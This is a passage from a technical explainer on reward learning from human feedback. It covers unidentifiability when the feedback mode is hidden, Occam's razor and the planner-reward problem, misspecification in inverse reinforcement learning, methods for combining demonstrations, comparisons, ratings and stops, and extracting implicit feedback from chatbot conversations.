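Larian and colleagues prove in general that if trajectories in a second environment differ in some combination of features that never varies in the first, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both environments.

### When the mode is hidden as well

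So far the learner has known what kind of feedback it was getting. Now suppose someone at a junction points left, and the learner doesn't know whether she means "go that way" or "don't go that way". The probability that she points left is:

| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each goal has a prior probability of 0.5, and the learner gives "instruction" a prior of 0.8. Summed over the modes, the probability that she points left is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the goal is on the left, and 0.26 if it is on the right. After seeing her point left once, the learner gives "left" a probability of 0.74.

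The effect of further signals depends on her habits. She may always use the same mode, or she may pick a mode afresh each time, giving instructions 80% of the time. If she keeps pointing left, the probability that the goal is on the left becomes:

| Number of signals | Same mode every time | Mode picked afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 1 |

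With a fixed mode, the learner's probability that the goal is on the left never rises above 0.80. After a few signals, only two explanations are still plausible: she is giving instructions and the goal is on the left, or she is giving warnings and the goal is on the right. Every further signal has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, so their odds stay at the designer's prior of 0.8 to 0.2. The learner learns nothing about her mode, and its final confidence that the goal is on the left equals its prior confidence that people who point are giving instructions.

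When she picks a mode afresh for each signal, each one favours "left" by 0.74 to 0.26, and the evidence accumulates. But this works only because the learner knows how often she gives instructions. If it doesn't, and she points left 74% of the time in the long run, it can't tell whether the goal is on the left with 80% instructions or on the right with 80% warnings. Knowing only that she gives instructions more often than warnings would be enough to break this tie. If the two are equally common, she points left half the time wherever the goal is, so her pointing provides no evidence about the goal.

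The same thing happens whenever a change in the mode can undo a change in the objective. For two explanations, (r, m) and (r′, m′), the odds after n pieces of feedback are

P(r, m | c₁, …, cₙ) / P(r′, m′ | c₁, …, cₙ) = [P(r, m) / P(r′, m′)] × [P(c₁ | r, m) / P(c₁ | r′, m′)] × … × [P(cₙ | r, m) / P(cₙ | r′, m′)].

This assumes that the mode stays the same and that the pieces of feedback are independent given the objective and the mode. If each possible piece of feedback has the same probability under both explanations, each factor after the first is 1, and the odds stay at the prior odds however much feedback arrives.

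Such a tie matters only if r and r′ call for different actions. A robot that can't tell a literal walker from a pedagogic one can still learn whether grass is allowed, because both kinds will eventually walk on it if it is allowed.

Different combinations of beliefs and objectives can also explain the same feedback. If a person praises a robot for clearing the table, she may care about clear tables, or she may care about clean dishes and wrongly believe that the robot washed them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what feedback can reveal when the learner already has a model of how the person forms such beliefs. It calls the model *complete* if any change to the reward that leaves her feedback unchanged also leaves the true scores of the trajectories unchanged. With a complete model, the feedback is enough to determine those scores. The hard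 part is getting the model, which the learner can't simply infer from the same feedback.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest theory will not separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

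"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which stands for everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π, so a pair fits if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is almost trivial: for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, for the same reason.

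A learner in this position can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which it will lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose. For example, if one lever is worth 1 point and another −1, with no clue as to which is which, pulling the wrong lever loses 2 points relative to the right one. Tossing a coin limits the learner's average loss to 1, half of that maximum, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

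Results of this kind usually go away once we assume that simpler explanations are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a woman always carries her mug low. Here are three explanations that nobody would accept:

- She doesn't want anything, and her planner just produces these movements.
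- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner picks whatever earns the most reward at once.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever earns the least.

All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any program that produces a fitting pair of planner and reward function can be made to produce her behaviour by adding a short step that runs the planner on the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and each of the three consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code.

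The feedback fits equally well whether she wants the mug low and is good at getting what she wants, which is the sensible explanation, or wants it high and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). Describing the flipped pair (−p, −R) takes at most a few more symbols than describing the original. The pointing example has the same structure, with the warning corresponding to the flipped planner.

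Which explanation is simplest depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, one where operations such as flipping a sign take little code.

The argument also requires the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the silly ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to specify how biased people are in every situation. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, even with themselves on different occasions, and that philosophers and economists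 have looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes without finding one.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. If people's brains contain something like the sensible planner and the sensible reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both. The silly explanations would then be slightly longer, because each includes the behaviour and so would contain both too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one, so the pair must be longer if no short program can extract that information from the behaviour. So far nobody has found such a program. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong evidence, because we know too little about how brains produce behaviour.

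The success of physics doesn't refute this argument, because inferring an objective takes more than accurate prediction. Physicists could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, yet they do well by preferring simple laws. But a physicist who can predict every experiment has most of what she needs, whereas a robot that can predict everything a person will do still doesn't know which of her actions to help with and which to protect her from.

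What people say they want helps to identify their objective only if the learner assumes that they mean it. For example, someone on the sofa might say that she would be at the gym if she had more self-control. This rules out the theory that she wants nothing, provided the learner assumes she is sincere. Without that assumption, her words are just more behaviour, and whatever her objective is, some planner would produce them.

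That mild assumption is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a claim about people's wants or rationality that observation alone can't supply. Even if their conjecture is false, the learner needs at least one normative assumption to rule out the mirror image, because a program that picks the highest-scoring action is no shorter than one that picks the lowest. Assuming that people are right more often than wrong would be enough for the mug. How many more assumptions a learner would need to handle people's actual biases is an open question, and the answer does depend on the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set will be enough.

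### Which errors in the model of the person are tolerable?

If the learner has to assume something about the person, it matters how wrong that assumption can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that, under its model of the person, would produce exactly the behaviour it sees. They judge this function by two standards. The looser one requires it to make the same policies optimal as the true reward function, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

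| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person never makes a mistake | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best action in each state is also the most common | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

(In the maximum causal entropy model, the person values keeping her actions random as well as collecting reward.)

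The middle row shows that the Boltzmann model can work even when people don't follow its formula. Their mistakes can have almost any pattern, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every state. Boltzmann demonstrators whose β differs from the assumed value meet this condition, and so do people with many kinds of bias. The theorem also requires that people take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this.

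The theorem's converse also holds, so the learner has no guarantee if people regularly prefer a worse action in even one state. Someone who points at the wrong exit as a warning fails the theorem's condition at every junction, which is why mistaking her warnings for instructions is much worse than misjudging how careful she is.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can have a prize worth 5 points now or one worth 8 points in five steps. If her discount factor is 0.9, the larger prize is worth 8 × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 points to her today, so she usually takes the smaller one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the smaller prize is worth at least 95% as much as the larger, when the true figure is 62.5%. A robot that plans with the learned rewards and a discount factor of 0.99 won't wait for the larger prize, even though it should.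 The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Under these theorems a reward function is either right or wrong, so they can't show whether a slightly wrong discount factor does only slight damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between the learned and the true reward function, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' experiments, in which small errors stayed small, because those experiments covered only some easy cases. A designer who wants a guarantee needs to account for the large errors that are possible.

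### What makes the objective identifiable again?

The easiest remedy is often to observe the person when the learner already knows what she wants. If the goal is on the left and she points left, the probability that she gives instructions rises from 0.80 to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.97. If her mode stays the same, the ceiling for later goals also rises to 0.97. A second such signal raises it to 0.997.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns learners that must infer both how people behave and what they want from one stream of data. A learner can avoid this by first learning how people behave in known cases, and then inferring what they want. Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised method also relies on known cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and others tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and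 ran into significant practical difficulties. Known cases also help only if the person's habits carry over to new ones. If she picks a mode independently for each signal, the learner can't use the discovery that one signal was an instruction to interpret the next.

In the pointing example, a stable habit therefore causes the ceiling of 0.80 when there is a single unknown goal, but it also lets the learner apply what it learns in one task to another. This can work even without a known case. Suppose the person has a new goal each day, and the learner knows that 70% of her goals are on the left. If she always gives instructions, she will point left on 66% of days, and if she always gives warnings, on 34%. After enough days the learner can tell which she does. If she gives instructions, a single point to the left then makes "left" 95% probable. The method fails if her goals are evenly split,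 because she will point left half the time whether she gives instructions or warnings.

Feedback from several environments can resolve other ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues find that most modes leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, and they suggest that data from several could reduce it. Larian and colleagues built on this idea with an algorithm that first picks environments that together allow every available constraint on the reward weights, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grids with the same objective but different layouts, holding out ten. With feedback from an average of four to seven grids, depending on the mode, the learned rewards led to no loss on the held-out grids. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some loss in every mode. However, the teacher in their experiment knows the true weights and never makes a mistake, so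 the results show that sufficient feedback exists, not that a learner would know to ask for it.

If the mode is hidden, the new environment must be one where the modes produce different feedback. A second junction with two exits would not help. At a junction with three exits, an instruction points to the goal, while a warning can point to either of the two wrong exits. Suppose instructions point to the goal 90% of the time and to each other exit 5% of the time, while warnings point to each wrong exit 45% of the time and to the goal 10% of the time. If the person points left once, the learner gives "left" a probability of 0.74, as before. If she points left five times, the probability rises to 0.98 and no longer has a ceiling below 1, because someone giving warnings would have pointed at the other wrong exit by then. Interaction-Grounded Learning relies on a similar asymmetry when it assumes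 that random actions usually fail. The ambiguity returns if she only warns about the left exit.

The last remedy is a second channel of feedback. Suppose the learner has reached its ceiling of 0.80 probability for "left" and starts walking left, and the person has a stop button whose meaning is clear. She lets a robot carry on 90% of the time if it is going the correct way and 10% of the time if it isn't. If she doesn't press the button, the odds for "left" rise from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. The learner can also conclude that she was probably giving instructions, which will help it interpret her next signal. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together always leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided each can detect some change in the objective that the other misses.

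A second channel helps less if its mode is undeclared. Suppose the person also says "left", and the learner is just as unsure whether her words are instructions or warnings. If the mode of her words is independent of the mode of her gestures, endless agreement between the two raises the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.94. If she uses the same mode for both, the ceiling stays at 0.80.

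## Does mixing modes make the learned reward more robust?

Different feedback modes leave different gaps, so a learner can use one mode to fill the gaps in another. Baur and colleagues show this with maps of the rewards a learner inferred on a 10 × 10 grid. Two demonstrations made the learner confident about the squares along the demonstrated path but not about most of the others. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner sometimes gave high rewards to squares that trajectories merely passed through often. Ratings were enough to locate the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Stops marked bad squares without showing where to go instead. The learner came close to the true reward function when the feedback was combined.

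But each mode also gives the designer another chance to be wrong about the person. Mixing modes makes the reward function more robust only if errors in one mode don't spoil the evidence from the others.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* describes the standard way to combine two modes, which is to train on demonstrations and then fine-tune the result with comparisons. Ibarz and others did this for Atari games in 2018, and Bıyık and others for robots in 2020.

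The argument for this order is that a robot can choose which two trajectories to ask about, but not which demonstration it gets. If the person first shows the mug going to the left end of the table, the robot can then ask whether she prefers a high or a low path to that end, instead of asking which end she wants. If all the feedback were fixed in advance, the order would make no difference, because the learner multiplies the same likelihoods either way.

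The order does matter when a designer trains a neural network in stages, because the second stage can overwrite what the network learned in the first. The same paper reports scores for DeepIRL, a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations, with and without a second stage of comparisons. The two-stage version replaced half of the demonstrations with comparisons. Each score is the best of four training settings, and higher is better.

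| Simulated task | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running on two legs) | 1,790 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking (crossing a grid beside a cliff) | 849 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −159 | −1,720 |
| Ant (running on four legs) | 1,780 | −766 |

The difference on Half Cheetah is within the margin of error, but the two-stage version did much worse on the other tasks. Even its Cliff Walking score of 1 slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers excluded 7 of the 16 runs as outliers with extreme losses. According to the paper, a learner trained in stages may forget information that only the demonstrations contain. The two-stage version may also have done worse because it had fewer demonstrations.

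### How far to trust each mode

Designers often use the same β for every mode, although answering a question may be much easier than steering a robot. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much worse this makes the learned reward. They simulated people on a grid of coloured tiles, where the learner had to infer the reward for each of four colours. Before the learner began, they estimated each simulated person's β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. To do this, they gave the person known reward functions, asked for feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. The estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average.

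When the simulated people were careless, a learner with the fitted β did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and almost as well as one that knew the true value. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option g points worse than the best one, the likelihood of her true reward function is at most exp(−β · g). A learner that assumes a high β therefore nearly rules out her true reward function after a single mistake.

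When a learner combines modes, an overestimated β can also let a bad mode outweigh a good one. Suppose a person correctly answers three comparisons, each between options one point apart, but then demonstrates the worse of two routes that are four points apart. The learner is deciding between her true objective and its mirror image, under which the worse option in each pair becomes the better one. If β is 1 for both modes, the comparisons favour the true objective by e³, or 20 to 1, but the demonstration favours the mirror image by e⁴, or 55 to 1, so the learner favours the wrong objective by 2.7 to 1. With the correct β of 0.1 for demonstrations, the demonstration would favour the mirror image by only 1.5 to 1, and the learner would favour the right objective by about 13 to 1.

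Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. One of their supporting proofs is wrong. They claim that if someone always chooses the best option, no reward function explains her choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. But a reward function that favours her choices by a wider margin explains them better at any finite β above zero. The simulations still support the advice, because robots behaved about as well with an underestimated β as with the right one. However, the robots estimated the colours' values less accurately when β was underestimated, and such errors can matter in a new environment.

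Fitting β can also partly compensate for systematic biases. It helped with simulated people who cared too little about the future, or who judged a trip mostly by its most intense moment. It didn't help with those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next, perhaps because the best β for them varied from one objective to another.

One of the better reasons to mix modes is that a bias may affect only some of them. Someone who misjudges how slippery a floor is will give poor demonstrations, but she can still compare two finished trips because she can see how they turned out.

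### Which mode is worth asking for?

The best mode to ask for also depends on β. Suppose the mug belongs in one of eight places, all equally likely, and a careless demonstrator might also leave it in any of 92 others. The right place is worth 1 point and every other place 0. The table shows how many bits of information the robot can expect to gain from one piece of feedback. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit.

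| β | One demonstration | One comparison between two of the eight places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 2.98 bits | 0.25 bits |

A careful demonstrator almost always shows the robot the right place, whereas a comparison helps only if one of the two places offered is right. But a careless demonstrator usually leaves the mug in one of the 92 irrelevant places. A comparison then works better because the robot has already excluded those places from the options.

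Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations, even when people were equally careful in every mode. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor rule for people who find demonstrations difficult.

They also tested robots that chose which mode to ask for. In one test, the simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Using the right values to choose the questions made a large difference, because a robot that assumed a β of 1 throughout underestimated how useful comparisons would be. In another test, the person's β was below 1 for every mode, and using the right values to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

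Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons on the coloured grid. The researchers gave them slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose between the two modes.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and its margins of error are calculated as if each person's five trials were independent. The method also needs people to give feedback on an objective the researchers assign. It ignores how much effort each kind of feedback takes, although clicking on one of two trajectories is much easier than steering a robot across a grid.

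### Averaging separate reward functions

A simple way to combine modes is to train a reward function on each one and average their outputs. Metz and colleagues did this with ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A program generated about 10,000 items of each kind for each task. Each description gave the average true reward of a group of similar states and actions. Reward functions trained on descriptions, or on comparisons between them, generally worked best, but few people could supply descriptions this precise.

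The average of all six reward functions matched the best single mode on Half Cheetah. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, it did no better than a typical single mode, and giving more weight to functions with more certain predictions didn't solve this problem. The average used about six times as much feedback as any single function, so these results are weak support for mixing.

In preliminary runs on Half Cheetah, the researchers averaged smaller groups of modes. Every pair without corrections did better than either mode alone. Corrections were the worst single mode, and mixtures that included them tended to do worse. Each result comes from only four runs, but the results suggest that a designer may gain more by dropping a bad mode than by adding another good one.

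Averaging is harmless when the reward functions agree on the best policy, because that policy also gets the highest reward under their average. When they disagree, the outcome depends on the size of their rewards. Suppose one function gives trajectory A a reward of 10 and trajectory B a reward of 0, although it was trained on no data about B. Another function, trained on many ratings of both, gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3. The average is 5.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so the robot chooses A, even though only the second function was trained on data about both.

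### One reward function for every mode

Baur and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a single reward function to all the feedback. Their method, MAVRL, uses one neural network to give each state and action a mean reward and a variance, which measures how uncertain the reward is. A second network estimates the total future reward from each action, because the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops depend on it. Training repeats four steps:

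1. Take a batch of feedback from each mode.
2. Draw rewards at random from the first network's current means and variances.
3. Calculate the probability of the feedback under those rewards, using each mode's own likelihood.
4. Adjust both networks to make the feedback more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the prior and another for disagreement between the networks.

Baur and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of a robot trained on the true reward. On four tasks, MAVRL scored between 93.5 and 100, while averaging separate reward functions scored between 47.3 and 94.1. On small grids, MAVRL was about 30 times faster than a more exact method of calculating the posterior.

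It is less clear that MAVRL benefits from having several modes. In the main experiment, the researchers gave each mode a fixed amount of feedback, so a learner with all four modes had far more feedback than a learner with one. They then repeated the experiment, giving every learner the same total amount of feedback.

| Task | Best single mode | All four modes, more feedback | Best single mode, equal totals | All four modes, equal totals |
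|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with few rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Swinging up a double pendulum | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Balancing a pole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

When the total amount of feedback was the same, using all four modes brought no clear gain on any task and clearly hurt on the grid with a trap. Some pairs did much better than all four together. Demonstrations and ratings scored 99.1 on the grid with a cliff and 88.2 on the grid with few rewards. But a designer wouldn't know in advance which pair to use. The researchers also chose how to divide the feedback between modes by trying at least 125 settings for each combination and scoring them with the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

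The stronger argument for mixing comes from a test in which Baur and colleagues made one mode unreliable without adjusting the learner's model of it. They generated almost random comparisons, with a β of 0.01, while the learner assumed 5. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the learner assumed 10. They also added noise to the ratings and simulated a person who was much slower to stop the robot than the learner expected. With reliable feedback, the learner with all four modes had scored 100 on both grids below.

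| Unreliable mode | Cliff, that mode alone | Cliff, all four modes | Few rewards, that mode alone | Few rewards, all four modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 46.9 | 90.3 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Demonstrations | 15.0 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 50.0 |
| Ratings | 29.6 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 29.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| All four at once | – | 43.2 | – | 50.0 |

The other modes made up for unreliable comparisons, ratings or stops almost completely, but not for unreliable demonstrations. On these grids, only one of the 385 pieces of feedback in the full set was a demonstration, yet making it unreliable did about as much damage as making everything unreliable, so a designer can't judge a mode's influence by counting its items. The demonstration probably mattered this much because it consisted of many choices, and the learner assumed that each was nearly perfect. Ghosal and colleagues found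 the same danger in overestimating β.

Baur and colleagues also changed the environments after training while keeping the learned reward functions fixed. When actions on the grids went wrong more often, robots that had learned from all four modes lost less performance than those that had learned from one. In Lunar Lander with stronger gravity and wind, learning a reward from the full set of modes or from demonstrations alone worked much better than imitating the demonstrations. These tests changed the effects of actions but not what was in the environments, so they don't show how the learned functions would score something new, like the lava in the earlier example of a hand-written reward function.

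### Turning every mode into an ordering

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* converts all feedback into orderings of trajectories. A comparison places one trajectory above another. A good demonstration goes above everything the robot has done so far, and a deliberately bad one goes below everything the robot has done. If the person has ranked several demonstrations, the learner includes that order too.

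The method, LEOPARD, treats each trajectory in an ordering as a choice from a set that contains it and everything ranked below it. If the person ranks C above B and B above A, the likelihood with β = 1 is

exp(r(C)) / [exp(r(C)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(A))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(A))].

This formula includes only trajectories that the person or the robot has produced, so the learner doesn't have to sum over all possible trajectories. The robot practises with the current reward function, adds its new attempts to the orderings, and then updates the reward function.

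Comparing each demonstration separately with the robot's behaviour prevents a mistake that a learner could make by comparing them only as a group. Suppose the robot can only do A so far, and the person demonstrates B and C. The group comparison can be satisfied by giving C a very high reward, so the learner may still rank B below A. If the robot must learn B before it can do C, it may never progress beyond A.

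With half its feedback from good demonstrations and half from comparisons, LEOPARD beat the two-stage method on all four tasks, for example by 5,650 to 1,540 on Half Cheetah. The researchers then kept the overall amount of feedback roughly constant and varied the mixture:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
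| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Mixtures had the highest averages on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but the scores varied too much between runs to show that either mixture was better than good demonstrations alone. (According to the paper's text, the full mixture did best on Cliff Walking, but in its table the mixture of good and bad demonstrations did.) Replacing some good demonstrations with bad ones clearly hurt performance on Half Cheetah and Ant. This may be because there are many ways to fail at running, and each bad demonstration shows only one.

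Comparisons combined with good demonstrations did fairly well on every task, while comparisons alone failed on Cliff Walking. Mixing the two therefore looks useful when a designer doesn't know which mode will suit the task, though good demonstrations alone were just as dependable in these tests.

Orderings also involve assumptions about the feedback mode. LEOPARD assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the robot does, including its future attempts. If the robot outperforms the demonstrator, the learner will rank the robot's best attempts too low. In Cliff Walking, the robot's early attempts could be as bad as the bad demonstrations, so the researchers had to stop ranking those attempts above the demonstrations.

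Mehta and Losey's method, in which people choose between demonstrations, corrections and rankings, also compares each demonstration with slightly altered versions of the same path. The LEOPARD paper objects that this discards the information that a demonstration is better than most other trajectories, not just the altered versions. For example, if someone carries a mug past the left side of a laptop, the altered versions also pass on the left. The learner can find out how much space to leave, but not whether passing on the right would have been worse.

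This loss of information may help if the learner is unsure of the mode. Mistaking a demonstration for a correction, or the reverse, does less harm if the learner would compare the path with the same neighbours either way. But the learner still assumes that the person preferred her path to its neighbours, which is false if she bumped the arm or couldn't move it precisely. Baur and colleagues add that the designer still influences how much each mode counts, for example by choosing how often to sample from it.

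### When the sources disagree

Multiplying likelihoods can give a misleading answer when two sources conflict. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for three heights of the mug, and demonstrations and comparisons lead it to different conclusions:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Comparisons only | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.899 |
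| Both, multiplied | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Both, averaged | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each source gives "medium" a low probability, but multiplying the probabilities makes it the clear favourite. This is correct if the learner has the right model of both sources, because "medium" is the only height that neither source almost rules out. But if its model of one source is wrong, the person probably wants the mug low or high. Averaging the probabilities keeps both of those heights plausible, so the robot has a good reason to ask another question.

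The disadvantage of averaging is that agreement between the sources no longer makes the learner more confident. If both sources give "low" a probability of 0.8 and split the rest evenly, multiplying their distributions raises "low" to 0.97, while averaging leaves it at 0.8.

A learner can compromise by assuming a 20% chance that each source is unrelated to the objective. It then gives "medium" a probability of only 0.17 when the sources conflict, and "low" a probability of 0.92 when they agree. This applies the earlier remedy for accidental pushes to a whole source instead of a single push.

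Combining sources cautiously is harder with realistic reward functions, because the learner can't list every candidate. A method by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) generates trajectories using reward functions that fit the comparisons, then infers a reward function from those trajectories. The LEOPARD paper criticises this method as computationally expensive and limited to linear reward functions in small environments.

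### Wrong labels do more than add noise

Apart from Ghosal and colleagues' study with seven people, the experiments in this section used simulated feedback. The learners also knew the mode of every item. Even in Baur and colleagues' experiments with unreliable comparisons, the learner correctly treated them as comparisons. Metz and colleagues also tested noise and found that a moderate amount sometimes improved the robot's performance. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a wrong mode label can push the learner in the same direction every time.

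In the earlier example with trajectories A, B and C, the person had objective 2, but each comparison that the learner mistook for a demonstration multiplied the odds of objective 1 by 2.7. Assuming a β of 0.1 instead of 1 would only delay the mistake, because the odds would be 2.7 to 1 after ten such comparisons but about 22,000 to 1 after a hundred.

Adding a correctly labelled mode may not fix it either. Suppose that, for every mislabelled answer, the learner also gets a correctly labelled comparison between B and C. With β = 1, the person chooses C 88% of the time. Each comparison then favours objective 2 by a typical factor of 2.3, which is less than the factor of 2.7 by which each mislabelled answer favours objective 1. The learner will become more and more confident in the wrong objective, even though half of its feedback is correctly labelled and comes from a fairly careful person.

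## What happens when language models learn from undeclared user feedback?

After a chatbot answers, the user may correct the answer, rephrase the request, praise the result, add a request or change the subject, and nothing labels the reply as any of these. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and replies "Make it vegan." If she said earlier that she was vegan, she may be correcting the chatbot. She may also have only just decided that she wants a vegan dish, or she may like the recipe and want a second one for a guest. Unlike the unlabelled signals in Interaction-Grounded Learning, her words have a known meaning, but the learner still has to work out whether she is criticising the first answer.

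### Sorting the replies

Early work mostly avoided interpreting users' messages. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes scoring each chatbot reply by whether the user wrote back, how long their message was, and what mood a classifier detected in it. These measures are coarse, since a user who leaves may be annoyed or may have got what they came for.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted messages by what the person was doing. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained explicit feedback, 101 pieces in all:

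| What the person does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out a mistake only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The researchers then gave this list to Mixtral, an open language model, and prompted it to find the feedback. Mixtral flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the human annotations, and it labelled 38 of those with the right type. It never confused praise with complaint, and many of its false alarms were debatable. For example, after a chatbot had explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, but the researcher considered it a new question.

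The list of types was essential. When the researchers asked Mixtral simply to find passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it flagged 693, and none matched. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help either, because Mixtral gave the top rating to over 96% of the passages.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a harder test, in which the classifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to label every user message after the first. With a prompt that included worked examples, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, but it found only 36% of all the feedback. It chose the right one of six labels 49% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier prompt.

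In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in users' messages. They measured its agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.69 on satisfaction and 0.50 on dissatisfaction, about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so part of the difficulty lies in the messages rather than the classifier.

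Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Shi and colleagues found feedback in about 12.8% of the conversations with more than one exchange in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues read 34 random conversations from the same collection and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages. The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large, so the two groups must have counted different things as feedback.

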